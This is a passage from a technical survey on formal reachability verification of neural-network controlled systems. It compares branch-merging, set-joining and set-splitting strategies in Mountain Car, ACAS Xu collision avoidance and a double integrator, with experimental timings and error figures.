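Before deleting the child, the tool must establish that the child lies inside the parent. This is hard for Taylor models in general. *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper and Althoff, 2019) shows that Taylor models and zonotopes are both special cases of polynomial zonotopes. A zonotope is a Taylor model with only linear terms and no remainder, so a test that worked for all Taylor models would also have to work for all zonotopes.

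Kulmburg and Althoff proved in *On the co-NP-Completeness of the Zonotope Containment Problem* that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether one zonotope lies inside another. Their proof covers the case in which the inner zonotope is a cube, so putting a box around the child does not make the problem easy, because the difficulty comes from the shape of the parent.

The test is much simpler if inequalities describe the parent. One then only has to find how far the inner set extends in the direction of each inequality, as Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling*. In six dimensions, a box has 12 inequalities, while a zonotope with 60 generators can have almost 11 million, by the formula that Kulmburg and Althoff give.

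An approximate answer would not avoid the problem. Eisenbrand and colleagues' algorithm either finds a point of the inner set that lies outside the outer set or reports that the inner set fits into an enlarged copy of the outer set. In the second case, a verification tool could delete the child only by enlarging the parent, which adds over-approximation error.

These results matter less for Mountain Car because it has only two state variables, and the zonotope problem can be solved exactly in polynomial time when the number of dimensions is fixed. But the car's Taylor models are curved, so checking whether a point lies in one requires solving polynomial equations. The same check for a zonotope requires only a linear program, which is standard and fast.

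The tool must replace the parent with its bounding box before deleting a child whose box lies inside it. Comparing the boxes but leaving the parent unchanged would be unsound. For example, suppose the parent is the arc of points (s, s²), with s between −1 and 1. Its bounding box runs from −1 to 1 in the first coordinate and from 0 to 1 in the second. A child consisting of the point (0, 1) lies inside this box but not on the arc, so if the tool deleted the child and continued with the arc, it would lose a reachable state.

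### The merging rule

Verisig already turns a branch into a box whenever its remainder grows too large. Waite and colleagues look for children only at these moments, hence the name opportunistic merging. At each step, the rule is:

```
for each remaining branch P:
    if P's remainder is too large:
        replace P by its box
        for each other remaining branch C in the same mode:
            compute a box around C
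            if C's box lies inside P's box in every variable:
                delete C
```

In the example above, suppose the right branch needs a reset after the second step. The tool replaces it with the box from −0.4837 to −0.4687 in position and from 0.0057 to 0.0136 in velocity, finds that the left branch fits inside this box, and deletes the left branch. If the reset came one step earlier, the left branch would extend 0.001 outside the box and the tool would keep it.

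With two state variables, the test takes four comparisons per pair of branches. Even with 300 branches at one step, checking every branch against every other would take about 360,000 comparisons, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second.

The child's box may be larger than the child, but this can only lead the tool to keep a branch it could have deleted. For example, term-by-term bounds on 2 − s − s² give 0 to 3 instead of 0 to 2.25, so the test fails for a parent's box from 0 to 2.5 even though the child fits inside.

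### Why deletion is sound

Waite and colleagues describe the rule without proving that it is sound. A proof takes only a few lines.

Suppose the branches at step t together contain every reachable state, and the tool deletes a child C because its box lies inside the parent's new box P. If a run of the car passes through a state x in C at step t, then x also lies in P, so the parent covers the run at that step. The car's next state depends on x and on the measurement error, whose bound depends on the region containing x, not on the branch. The sets the tool computes from P allow for every state in P and every permitted error, so they contain the run at step t + 1 and, by the same argument, at every later step.

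If the tool later deletes P because it lies inside another box, that box covers the run from then on in the same way. Soundness only requires the computed sets that follow from P to contain the states that the car can actually reach. They may not contain the sets that would have followed from C, because each branch accumulates its own over-approximation error, but the proof does not need them to.

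The argument has three conditions:

- Both branches must be at the same time step, since the reachable set at step 40 says nothing about where the car is at step 41.
- Both must be in the same discrete mode, which includes the same point in the control loop.
- The test must cover every stored variable that affects the future, including any thrust that the controller has computed but the plant has not yet applied.

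The last condition is easy to overlook. Suppose the tool compares two branches just after the controller has acted. The parent covers all the child's positions and velocities, but its stored thrust lies between 0 and 0.2, while the child's is −1. If the tool deleted the child, the next set would omit cars whose velocity is at least 0.0015 lower than the parent's thrust would produce. Comparing the branches after the plant has moved avoids this omission, because the controller will then compute a new thrust from the position and velocity.

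The tool must also delete branches one at a time. If two branches have identical boxes, each box contains the other, so a program that marked all the children before deleting any would remove both branches. Under the rule above, a deleted branch can no longer serve as a parent, so one of the two always remains.

### Why deletion adds no error

Shrink-wrapping usually enlarges a set, but opportunistic merging causes no extra shrink-wrapping. The tool shrink-wraps a branch based on that branch's own remainder, so the parent becomes the same box at the same step whether or not it has children. The parent's later sets are also the same, because the tool propagates each branch separately.

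The sets computed with merging are therefore all among those computed without it, so the total area they cover at every step is the same or smaller. It can be smaller because the deleted child's later sets might have extended beyond the parent's, even though the extra area contained no additional real states.

This proof assumes that branches do not affect one another in any other way. If the tool merged branches whenever their number exceeded a limit, deleting one could change which branches it merged and make the sets larger or smaller.

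### No merging compared with opportunistic merging

Waite and colleagues ran the same computation for two to seven regions, with and without the rule, using the borders from the genetic algorithm. The table gives the average time to compute 90 steps and the width of the largest set at any step.

| Regions | No merging (s) | Opportunistic merging (s) | Time saved | Largest set, both methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
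| 2 | 3,260 | 2,405 | 26% | 0.456 |
| 3 | 2,508 | 2,084 | 17% | 0.203 |
| 4 | 2,822 | 2,261 | 20% | 0.168 |
| 5 | 4,463 | 2,729 | 39% | 0.163 |
| 6 | 5,687 | 3,323 | 42% | 0.154 |
| 7 | 11,605 | 5,249 | 55% | 0.115 |

The largest set has the same width with both methods in all six cases, as expected from the argument above. The measurement would not show small differences at other steps, but any such difference could only favour merging.

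The times appear to be averages for one of the 200 slices. If so, all 200 slices took 292 hours with seven regions and merging, at 5,249 seconds each. Geng and colleagues later reported a total of 256 hours for the same number of regions and the same largest set. On this reading, the rule saved about 350 hours with seven regions.

A run with only one region has no borders to split at, so it gives a baseline for estimating how much time could be saved. It took 1,066 seconds on average. With seven regions, the computation without merging took 10,539 seconds longer, and the rule removed about 60% of that extra time. With two regions, it removed about 39%. These percentages are rough because the single-region run also follows much larger sets.

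The savings tend to grow with the number of regions because more borders cause more splits, and the pieces are smaller on average and more likely to fit inside a neighbour. When the number of regions rose from two to seven, the time grew by a factor of 3.6 without merging and 2.2 with merging. Deleting a branch early also prevents its descendants from appearing. If a branch would have doubled every 20 steps, deleting it at step 30 leaves eight fewer branches at step 90.

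The trend is not perfectly regular, since two regions took longer than three with either method, and the rule saved a larger share of the time with two. A likely reason is that the largest set with two regions is 0.456 wide, more than twice as wide as with three, and a wide set can straddle even a single border for many steps. The study reports times but not numbers of branches, so it does not test this explanation directly.

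### Redundant branches that remain

The rule leaves some redundant branches in place, because a child may lie inside the union of two parents without lying inside either one. For example, if one parent covers positions from −0.50 to −0.48 and another covers −0.48 to −0.46, a child covering −0.49 to −0.47 is redundant, but the rule keeps it.

The slices are another source of duplication, since neighbouring slices start only 0.0001 apart and their later sets probably overlap heavily. However, the tool computes the slices in parallel, and the rule compares only branches within the same computation. Comparing branches across slices would require the computations to wait for one another at every step.

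The rule also skips any parent that does not need a reset. Such a parent may contain several children for many steps while its remainder stays below the threshold, and the tool has to follow them all until the reset. A higher threshold makes resets rarer, so the tool has fewer chances to delete children. The tool could reset the parent early to remove them sooner, but any error from that extra reset would be due to merging.

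## Greedy merging in the same car: time saved and error added

Waite and colleagues also tested greedy merging, in which the tool does not wait for a branch's remainder to grow too large but resets the branch as soon as doing so would let it delete another one. They describe this rule in a single sentence. One way to write it out is:

```
for each remaining branch P:
    compute a box around P
    find all other branches in the same mode whose boxes lie inside P's box
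    if there are any, or if P's remainder is too large:
        replace P by its box
        delete the branches found
```

Deletion is sound for the same reason as under opportunistic merging. But greedy merging causes some resets that would not otherwise happen, so any error they add is due to the merging.

### Where the error comes from

A reset keeps the parent's ranges of position and velocity, but the box also contains combinations of the two that the parent did not. These extra combinations cause error in later steps.

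Suppose the parent consists of cars along a line, with the rearmost cars moving fastest:

position = −0.48 + 0.010s
velocity = 0.010 − 0.001s

where s lies between −1 and 1. A second branch covers positions from −0.485 to −0.482 and velocities from 0.0095 to 0.0105. It fits inside the parent's box, so under greedy merging the tool resets the parent and deletes this child. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every car hold its velocity for the next five steps.

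| | Positions at the reset | Positions five steps later | Width five steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent without a reset | −0.490 to −0.470 | −0.435 to −0.425 | 0.010 |
| Child | −0.485 to −0.482 | −0.4375 to −0.4295 | 0.008 |
| Parent after a reset | −0.490 to −0.470 | −0.445 to −0.415 | 0.030 |

Without the reset, the cars at the back catch up with those at the front, and the parent becomes narrower. The box also contains slow cars at the back and fast cars at the front, which move apart. After five steps, the two branches together cover a range 0.0125 wide, while the box that replaced them has spread to 0.030.

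The tool cannot recover the lost relationship between position and velocity, so the extra states stay in the computation. A wider range of positions also leads to a wider range of possible thrusts from the controller, which widens the range of velocities at the next step. A larger box is more likely to contain other branches, so one early reset can lead to more. If a parent had a child at almost every step, the tool would reset it at almost every step, and the Taylor models would be little better than plain intervals.

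An early reset can also help, because it removes the parent's remainder before it grows. Whether greedy merging makes the sets larger overall therefore depends on the system and can only be determined by experiment.

### Larger sets can create new branches

Suppose a border between two regions lies at −0.42 in the same example. After five steps, neither of the original branches has reached it, but the box extends across it. The tool then has to split the box and follow two branches again, one of which contains no states from the original two.

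Merging sets can create new branches in any system with guards. Duggirala and Bak (2019), in *Aggregation Strategies in Reachable Set Computation of Hybrid Systems*, warn that a merged set can trigger transitions that the separate sets would not. Geng and colleagues likewise note that larger sets intersect several regions more often in Mountain Car. Greedy merging may have created new branches in the Mountain Car experiment, but this is only inferred, because Waite and colleagues did not publish the number of branches. If it did, deleting branches saved more time than the new ones added, since greedy merging was faster in every case.

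### Results for two to seven regions

The experiment used the same borders, car and controller as the test of opportunistic merging. The table compares the average time to compute 90 steps and the width of the largest set at any step.

| Regions | Greedy (s) | Opportunistic (s) | Change in time | Largest set, greedy | Largest set, opportunistic | Change in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,471 | 2,405 | −39% | 0.606 | 0.456 | +33% |
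| 3 | 1,815 | 2,084 | −13% | 0.287 | 0.203 | +41% |
| 4 | 1,617 | 2,261 | −28% | 0.246 | 0.168 | +46% |
| 5 | 1,819 | 2,729 | −33% | 0.237 | 0.163 | +45% |
| 6 | 2,130 | 3,323 | −36% | 0.219 | 0.154 | +42% |
| 7 | 3,096 | 5,249 | −41% | 0.154 | 0.115 | +34% |

Greedy merging reduced the computing time by 13% to 41% and made the largest set 33% to 46% wider. With seven regions, it took about a quarter as long as computing without merging. If the times are averages per slice of the starting range, greedy merging saved about 120 hours over all 200 slices compared with opportunistic merging.

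With seven regions, greedy merging removed about 81% of the extra time that branching added over a single-region run, while opportunistic merging removed about 60%. The main reason is probably that there are fewer branches, but a reset also replaces a long polynomial with a single linear term per variable, which may make the following steps faster to compute.

Greedy merging saved the least time with three regions, only 13%, and the computation took longer than with four regions. The larger boxes may have crossed the borders more often, but without branch counts this cannot be distinguished from the effect of where the borders lay.

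### When greedy merging is worth using

The table above compares the two rules at the same number of regions, but using fewer regions also saves time. With seven regions and opportunistic merging, the largest set is 0.115 wide and the computation takes 5,249 seconds. Switching to greedy merging cuts the time to 3,096 seconds and widens the largest set to 0.154. Opportunistic merging with five regions is faster still, at 2,729 seconds, and its largest set is 0.163 wide, only slightly wider than with greedy merging.

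Another alternative is to use no regions. Waite and colleagues compared their method with one that Cleaveland and colleagues published in 2024, whose error bound depends on the time step instead of the car's position. This method chooses a weight for each step, then calculates one weighted error score for each run, so it does not have to divide the permitted 5% failure probability among the 90 steps. Because the bound at any given step is the same everywhere in the valley, the sets never split at a border. The computation took 1,044 seconds, and the largest set was 0.225 wide.

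This time-based baseline was faster and tighter than greedy merging with two to five regions. Greedy merging with six regions gave a slightly smaller set than the baseline, at 0.219, but took twice as long. Opportunistic merging with three regions was faster and tighter than it, at 2,084 seconds and 0.203.

With greedy merging, only the seven-region setting gave a result that no other setting in the study matched on both time and size. The next table lists all the settings with this property. Simulated annealing, a search method that makes random changes and accepts fewer harmful ones as it proceeds, found the best borders for three regions. The genetic algorithm found the borders in the other rows.

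| Setting | Time (s) | Largest set |
|---|---|---|
| Time-based baseline | 1,044 | 0.225 |
| 3 regions, opportunistic merging | 2,075 | 0.200 |
| 4 regions, opportunistic merging | 2,261 | 0.168 |
| 5 regions, opportunistic merging | 2,729 | 0.163 |
| 7 regions, greedy merging | 3,096 | 0.154 |
| 7 regions, opportunistic merging | 5,249 | 0.115 |

Greedy merging with seven regions gave the same maximum set width, to three decimals, as opportunistic merging with six, and took 7% less time. It is therefore the best choice when a proof works with a set 0.154 wide but not with one 0.163 wide. If the set must be narrower than 0.154, opportunistic merging with seven regions is the only suitable option in the table.

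### A stronger baseline

The time-based method did better in the later paper by Geng and colleagues. In the first study, 100 runs determined the weights for the time steps. When Geng and colleagues used 200, the largest set shrank from 0.225 to 0.177, while the total computing time stayed at about 48 hours. This is both faster and tighter than opportunistic merging with three regions, which took 100 hours and had a largest set of 0.203. (In a test, 94.2% of runs stayed within the new time-based bounds, close enough to the 95% target for chance to explain the difference.)

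With four regions, the largest set was 0.168 wide, only 5% narrower than with the improved baseline, and the computation took 107 hours, more than twice as long. The evidence for using regions now comes mainly from the settings with six or seven regions, where the sets are clearly smaller.

Geng and colleagues also let the regions have different shares of the 5% failure probability. With six regions, this reduced the width of the largest set from 0.154 to 0.148, and the computation took 163 hours. They did not rerun greedy merging, but the settings that appear in both papers took 12% to 15% less time in the later one. With the same reduction, greedy merging with seven regions would take roughly 150 hours for a set 0.154 wide, still slightly faster than the new six-region setting but slightly less precise.

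### Limits of the experiment

The results come from one car, one controller and one image network. The car has only two state variables, which favours any method based on boxes. Le and colleagues warn that box resets tend to add significant error in high dimensions. Greedy merging would add such resets when branches overlap, which may happen often in a system with many guards.

Each of the 200 starting slices was also only 0.0001 wide, so nearly all the later width must come from the measurement error, the motion of the car and over-approximation. A larger starting set would cross more borders from the beginning, so greedy merging might save more time or add more error.

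The study gives one average time and one maximum size for each setting, without a measure of spread. It also tested greedy merging on only one set of borders for each number of regions, although the borders have a large effect. With seven regions and opportunistic merging, the largest set was 0.162 with borders from simulated annealing and 0.115 with borders from the genetic algorithm, a difference about as large as the effect of greedy merging. A 7% time advantage over a setting with different borders is therefore weak evidence that greedy merging is the better choice.

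The maximum width is also an incomplete measure of error, because it describes a single step. Geng and colleagues also added up the widths over all steps, and the two measures sometimes disagree. When the time-based method's weights were determined from 150 runs, the maximum width was 0.240 and the total was 6.219. With 100 runs, the maximum fell to 0.225 but the total rose to 6.611. No such totals exist for greedy merging, so we can't tell whether its sets were much wider for most of the run or only around the peak.

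Whether a proof succeeds can depend on when merging adds error. Geng and colleagues limited the number of branches for the racing car. Raising the limit from 25, the lowest they tried, to 50 increased the proven distance from the wall to 20 centimetres, and higher limits added only one more centimetre. The car comes closest to the wall just after the corner, and with the higher limits most of the merging happened later, when its error could no longer affect this distance.

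### Limiting the error of a merge

Opportunistic merging allows no early resets, while greedy merging allows every early reset that deletes a branch. An intermediate rule could allow an early reset only if the box is at most, say, 10% larger than the parent. Raising this limit would save more time and add more error.

The limit would have to apply to area or volume, because a reset leaves the width in each variable unchanged. In the example at the start of this section, the parent is a line and has no area, so the limit would prevent the reset. It would allow a reset if the parent already filled most of its box. The exact area of a curved set is hard to compute, but the tool could estimate it from the linear terms of the Taylor model. Area is still only a rough guide to how far the box will spread in later steps.

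No published study appears to have tested such a limit on early resets in a neural-network control system. The closest work is the method Geng and colleagues used for the racing car, which limits the number of branches instead of the error. When there are too many branches, the tool groups those whose boxes have nearby midpoints. It then averages the Taylor models in each group and widens the remainder until the result contains every model in the group.

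For example, the average of the models s and 0.2 + 0.8s is 0.1 + 0.9s. Each of the two differs from this average by at most 0.2, so the merged model is

0.1 + 0.9s + [−0.2, 0.2]

The merged set covers the range from −1.0 to 1.2, whereas the two originals together cover −1 to 1. Merging this way keeps more of the dependence on s than a box reset does, but it leaves a larger remainder, which may trigger a reset soon afterwards. Geng and colleagues suggest choosing the number of branches based on the permitted error, but leave this to future work.

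For systems with linear dynamics, a merging rule with an error limit has existed for more than a decade. *Flowpipe approximation and clustering in space-time* (2012) introduced a way to cover the reachable states with the smallest number of convex sets for a given error. Frehse (2015), in *Reachability of Hybrid Systems in Space-Time*, built it into a complete algorithm for systems with guards. For each of several fixed directions, the algorithm calculates how far the reachable set extends at each moment, which gives a curve over time. One convex set can cover any period in which all the curves are concave, meaning that they have no dips. To merge across a dip, the algorithm draws a straight line over it. The depth of the dip gives the added error, so the algorithm can calculate this error before it accepts the merge.

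Frehse's example is an object that falls from about 10 metres. The tool needed eight convex sets to cover the fall with an error limit of 0.1, and two with a total limit of 1. These sets follow one another in time, but the branches in Mountain Car exist at the same step, so the method would not carry over directly.

The same paper shows how much an error limit can matter over a long run. In a model of a power converter that switches every 25 microseconds, Frehse's algorithm computed 1,000 successive sets in about 900 seconds. An older algorithm without a strict error limit diverged within 50 sets. The two algorithms also differ in other ways, so the error limit may not be the only reason.

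Duggirala and Bak's algorithm merges all the sets that switch to the same mode, without a limit chosen in advance, and continues with the result. If a later set touches the unsafe states, the algorithm goes back to the first merged set on that path, splits it up and repeats the computation from there. It therefore computes more precisely only where a merge might have caused the proof to fail.

A version for Mountain Car could save the original parent and its children before each early reset and return to them if the proof failed. This would require more memory, and a difficult proof could mean repeating many computations. It would also be less conclusive than Duggirala and Bak's algorithm, which is for linear systems and checks them only at fixed time steps, where it can compute the sets exactly. If an unmerged set in their algorithm touches the unsafe states, a real simulation does too.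 In Mountain Car, the Taylor models would still contain over-approximation error after the tool had undone every merge, so the answer could remain "unknown".

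## Joining sets to cap their number in aircraft collision avoidance

Deleting branches that lie inside others, as in the Mountain Car study, does not help when there are none, so the number of branches can still grow exponentially. A tool can prevent this by joining branches whenever their number exceeds a cap. A join replaces two sets with one set that contains both. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to an aircraft collision avoidance system.

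### Two aircraft and five commands

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It issues turn commands to an aircraft (the ownship) when another (the intruder) comes near. The original design looks up its commands in tables that take up more than 2 gigabytes, which is too much for older aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to approximate the tables in about 3 megabytes.

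The system has five commands: a strong left turn (3 degrees per second), a weak left turn (1.5 degrees per second), the same two turns to the right, and "clear of conflict", which means no turn. It chooses one of 45 networks based on the previous command (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine intervals). Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons and computes a score for each command from the distance between the aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. The system issues the command with the lowest score.

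Clavière and colleagues assume that both aircraft fly at the same altitude, which leaves five networks, one for each previous command. The controller runs once per second. The intruder appears 8,000 feet away, at the assumed limit of the ownship's sensors, and flies straight on at 600 feet per second. The ownship flies at 700 feet per second and is not turning at first. The aircraft count as colliding if they come within 500 feet of each other. A proof of safety must show that the intruder leaves the 8,000-foot circle within 20 seconds without a collision. If the aircraft meet head-on, they are 500 feet apart in less than six seconds.

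### Why the sets branch

The Mountain Car controller outputs a thrust that varies continuously, so a single set can hold a range of thrusts. ACAS Xu has only five possible outputs, and two neighbouring states can lead to different turns. The tool therefore stores each branch as a box of aircraft states together with one command.

Suppose that, for the states in some box, the score for clear of conflict lies between 0.3 and 0.5, the score for weak left lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and all other scores are above 0.7. Only the first two commands could have the lowest score, so the tool has to continue with two branches, one for each.

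Both branches receive the whole box. A state in which the real system would always choose "clear of conflict" therefore also appears in the "weak left" branch, which adds over-approximation error. In Mountain Car, by contrast, the tool cuts the set at the border between two regions, so each branch contains mostly states from its own region.

With five commands, each branch can lead to five new ones every second. After 20 seconds, there could be 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion.

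### The algorithm

At each control step, the tool first computes where the aircraft can go. It does this by validated simulation, another name for the verified integration used to enclose the asteroid's orbit. The tool divides each second into ten parts and computes two boxes for each part, one containing all the states during that part and a tighter one containing the states at its end. The analysis therefore covers every moment of the flight. Clavière and colleagues criticise an earlier closed-loop method, from Julian and Kochenderfer's *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), for checking only separate instants.

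The tool then finds the possible commands by abstract interpretation, which means running a program on sets of values instead of single values. It converts the box of positions into ranges of distances and angles, passes these through the network using ReluVal, and gets an interval for each score. Every command that could have the lowest score produces a new branch. The command takes effect one second after the measurement because the real controller needs time to compute.

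Before the next step, the tool reduces the number of branches to the cap, written Γ:

```
while there are more than Γ branches:
    among all pairs with the same command,
        find the two boxes whose centres are closest
    replace them by the smallest box that contains both
    keep their command
```

The tool can join only branches with the same command, because the command determines how the ownship turns during the next second and which network runs after that. If the tool joined a weak-left branch with a strong-right branch and kept only "weak left", it would lose all the states that follow from the strong-right turn.

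All five commands may be possible at once, so the tool cannot always reduce the number of branches below five. Clavière and colleagues write that Γ must be greater than the number of commands, but Γ = 5 is enough, because the procedure stops once there are no more than Γ branches. Their experiment uses Γ = 5.

### What a join adds

Joining the boxes [0, 1]² and [2, 3]² gives [0, 3]². The join is sound because the new box contains both old ones. The original boxes have a total area of 2 and the new one has an area of 9, so 7 units of area lie in neither original box. Deleting a branch whose box lies inside another branch's box adds no area.

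In collision avoidance, joining two safe boxes can add the states between them where the aircraft collide. Suppose that the intruder is 1,000 to 1,500 feet to the left of the ownship in one branch and equally far to the right in another, and that both branches have the command "clear of conflict". Both are safe, but the smallest box that contains them also contains the ownship's position, so the tool can no longer rule out a collision after the join.

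As with greedy merging, a larger box can create new branches, here because wider score intervals make more commands possible. The tool then has to join these branches too.

The rule for choosing pairs uses only the centres of the boxes, and it can miss a join that would cost nothing. For example, take three branches with the same command:

- A is the box [0, 10]²
- B is the box [8, 9]², which lies inside A
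- C is the box [8, 9] × [11, 12], which lies just above A

Box A contains box B, so joining them would just give A. But the tool joins the boxes whose centres are closest. The centres of B and C are 3 apart and those of A and B are 4.9 apart, so it joins B and C, which adds an unnecessary strip between A and C. Checking for contained boxes first would avoid this error.

The distance formula also adds squared differences in feet and in radians without scaling them. A 90-degree (1.57-radian) difference in the intruder's relative heading therefore counts only as much as 1.57 feet of distance. As a result, the tool may join two boxes with nearly the same positions even if their relative headings are very different.

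With Γ = 5, the distances used to choose pairs matter only when fewer than five commands are possible. If all five are possible, the tool has to join all the branches that share a command, whatever order it chooses.

### What the cap guarantees

With Γ = 5, the tool simulates at most five branches and passes at most five boxes through the networks each second. Over 20 seconds, that is at most 100 simulations and 100 network analyses for each starting box. The computing time grows linearly with the number of steps if the time for each simulation and network analysis is bounded.

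The cap guarantees that the analysis will finish, but not that the result will be precise enough for a proof, because it does not limit the size of the boxes or the over-approximation error. If the proof fails, the tool can start again with smaller boxes, but the cap does not limit how many it will need.

### The experiment

The intruder can start anywhere on the 8,000-foot circle. A single box around this circle would also contain its centre, where the aircraft collide. Clavière and colleagues therefore divided the circle into 629 arcs of 80 feet and the possible headings at each arc into 316 ranges of 0.01 radians (about half a degree). This gave 198,764 cells, which the tool could analyse independently.

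If the tool could not prove a cell safe, it halved the cell in both position coordinates and in heading, which produced eight smaller cells. It could divide each of these once more if it still could not prove it safe, so one original cell could produce up to 64 cells. In the final result, each cell from the first division counted as one eighth of an original cell, and each from the second as one sixty-fourth.

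The tool proved 90.3% of the starting states safe in about 12 days, on a computer with two 12-core processors. The study did not search for actual collisions, so it is unknown whether any of the remaining 9.7% are unsafe. The hardest cases had the intruder ahead and to one side, where the tool proved only about 75% of the states safe. Elsewhere, it proved between 85% and 100% safe. Checking a 500-foot stretch of the circle took about 50,000 seconds in the hard regions and about 1,000 seconds or less in the others.

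Clavière and colleagues describe Γ as a trade-off between accuracy and speed, but they tested only Γ = 5, the lowest cap that always works, so they did not measure its effect. They also did not report the number of branches or joins. Some of the unproved cells may have failed because of joins, and others because of the boxes, the network analysis or a real danger of collision. Rerunning the failed cells with a cap of 10 or 20 would help separate these causes. Geng and colleagues did vary such a cap for the racing car, but that system and its merging method are too different for their results to predict the effect here.

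There is also a question about the model. In slides for a talk on this work in November 2020, Clavière and colleagues give these equations of motion:

x′ = −v_int sin ψ
y′ = v_int cos ψ − v_own
ψ′ = −u

Here x and y are the intruder's position relative to the ownship, ψ is its relative heading, v_int and v_own are the speeds, and u is the ownship's turn rate. If the axes turn with the ownship, as the networks' inputs require, x′ also needs the term uy and y′ needs −ux. At a distance of 8,000 feet and a turn rate of 3 degrees per second, these terms can reach about 420 feet per second. Without them, the equations describe an ownship that flies straight and an intruder that turns the opposite way. If the experiment used the slides' equations, the 90.3% applies to that encounter instead.

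### Tighter sets instead of joins

Another way to limit over-approximation is to apply each command only to the states that lead to it. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues did this with star sets in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*. A star set consists of a centre, a list of vectors and linear constraints on how the vectors may combine, and a tool can cut it exactly along a straight boundary. One of their two tools, nnenum, cuts a set into pieces until all the states in each piece lead to the same command.

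The method also records which set belongs to which command. If two commands are possible at every step, there are 512 sets at the tenth step, compared with 781,250 if the tool combined every set with every command. But the number still doubles at each step, because the method doesn't cap it.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues tested ten encounters in which the ownship's starting position could vary by 5,000 feet in either direction along one axis and by 200 feet along the other. Both nnenum and the second tool, NNV, proved all ten safe. nnenum averaged 172 seconds per encounter and NNV about 39 hours. They contrast this result with the 75% that Clavière and colleagues achieved for intruders from the side. However, the aircraft in the new tests start at least 43,736 feet apart, so the ownship has much more time to turn, and each test has only one heading and one speed for each aircraft. The results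 therefore do not show how many of the earlier unproved cells could be proved safe with star sets.

Clavière, Altieri-Sambartolomé and colleagues (2022), in *Etude comparative des méthodes pour la vérification des systèmes cyber-physiques*, compared the 2020 method, now a tool called SAMBA, with NNV and a third tool on 225 problems from three systems: ACAS Xu, a vertical collision avoidance system, and a cart that balances a pole. Of these problems, 97.3% were solved by at least one tool. On the vertical system, NNV did better than SAMBA because its tighter sets kept the number of branches from exploding. NNV spent 95% of its time on the physical motion and 5% on the networks.

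### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from the collisions. They also changed the controller slightly with state quantisation, which rounds the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the network. A given network then produces the same command for every state in a grid cell, so the tool runs it only once per cell and does not have to approximate its output.

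The tool first divides all possible collision states into small pieces, each with the command that was active during the last second. It then reverses the motion by one second, which it can do exactly because the turn rate is constant during that second. It runs the networks on all the grid cells that overlap the resulting set and discards those in which the controller would have given a different command. It repeats these steps for the remaining cells. If no cells remain, no flight can end in that piece of the collision set. If the tool reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, it has found a complete path to a collision.

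Such a path may exist only because of the rounding, so the tool replays it with the original networks. If the replay has no collision, the tool makes the grid finer and repeats the analysis. Bak and Tran prove that this process eventually either proves the rounded system safe or finds a collision in the original system.

For the full range of speeds, the tool started with 1,267,200 pieces and usually found a collision in the original system in less than a minute. In one case, the ownship was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into danger. These collisions occurred even under the favourable assumptions of perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight and an ownship that follows every command immediately.

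The method also proved that the rounded system is safe for a smaller range of ownship speeds, 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, at all the intruder speeds and headings considered. This proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. It does not cover the original, unrounded system, and it checks for collisions only once per second. Just below this range, at 964 feet per second, the tool found a collision in the original system.

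Random simulations rarely find such collisions. With the aircraft at equal altitude, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions per 1.5 million simulated flights. The fastest ownship in these collisions was flying at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision with the ownship flying at 882 feet per second.

The result from 2020 covers only one pair of speeds and starts at 8,000 feet, so the collisions do not contradict it. But because of these collisions, no tool can prove the original networks safe under all operating conditions, however small its over-approximation error. A proof can succeed only for a restricted set of conditions or a modified controller.

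### The state of closed-loop verification in 2026

Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, proposed eight test problems of increasing difficulty. The first varies only the intruder's starting position, while the last also varies the intruder's heading and speed and the ownship's speed. They considered the last problem too hard for the tools of the time. They also suggested variants with sensor noise, delayed commands and intruders that turn. Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues, in *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, combined nnenum with Verse, a tool that learns part of its error bounds from simulations, so their guarantee is only probabilistic.

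The ACAS Xu networks remain a common benchmark for checking a single pass through a network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes 186 such problems, with a time limit of 116 seconds each. A typical property is that the network commands a turn when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Proving this property does not guarantee that the aircraft will stay apart, because it does not cover their motion or later commands.

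The 2026 closed-loop competition described by Sasaki and colleagues omits ACAS Xu but includes VerticalCAS, a related system with nine networks and nine commands for climbing and descending. CORA does not support systems with several controllers, so its developers wrote a separate algorithm for this benchmark. It proved three of the eight variants safe and found violations in the other five, in less than a quarter of a second each. These variants are much smaller than the 2020 problem. They last only ten steps, the starting altitude varies by 4 feet, and the pilot's acceleration follows a fixed rule, whereas the full benchmark allows several choices.

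## Splitting sets to reduce error in a double integrator

In the collision avoidance study, joining branches limited their number but made the sets larger. A tool can instead split sets into smaller pieces, which takes more computing time but reduces the over-approximation error. Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, measured this trade-off on a double integrator, in which a controller sets the acceleration of an object moving along a line.

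### The system and the method

With position p, velocity v, acceleration u and time steps of one second, the equations are

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + vₜ + 0.5uₜ
vₜ₊₁ = vₜ + uₜ

The controller is a network with two hidden layers of five ReLU neurons each. Everett and colleagues trained it on 2,420 examples from a conventional controller that keeps the acceleration between −1 and 1. They wanted to prove that the object ends up in a small region around the origin after five steps and never enters a forbidden region.

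Their tool, Reach-LP, uses the CROWN method to bound the network's output above and below by linear functions of the state. Within each step, these bounds preserve the relationship between the state and the control input, which JuliaReach loses. In *Neural Network Verification in Control*, a tutorial on these methods, Everett (2021) measured an error of 1,590 on the double integrator with Reach-LP, compared with 654,556 for a method that bounds the network and the motion separately.

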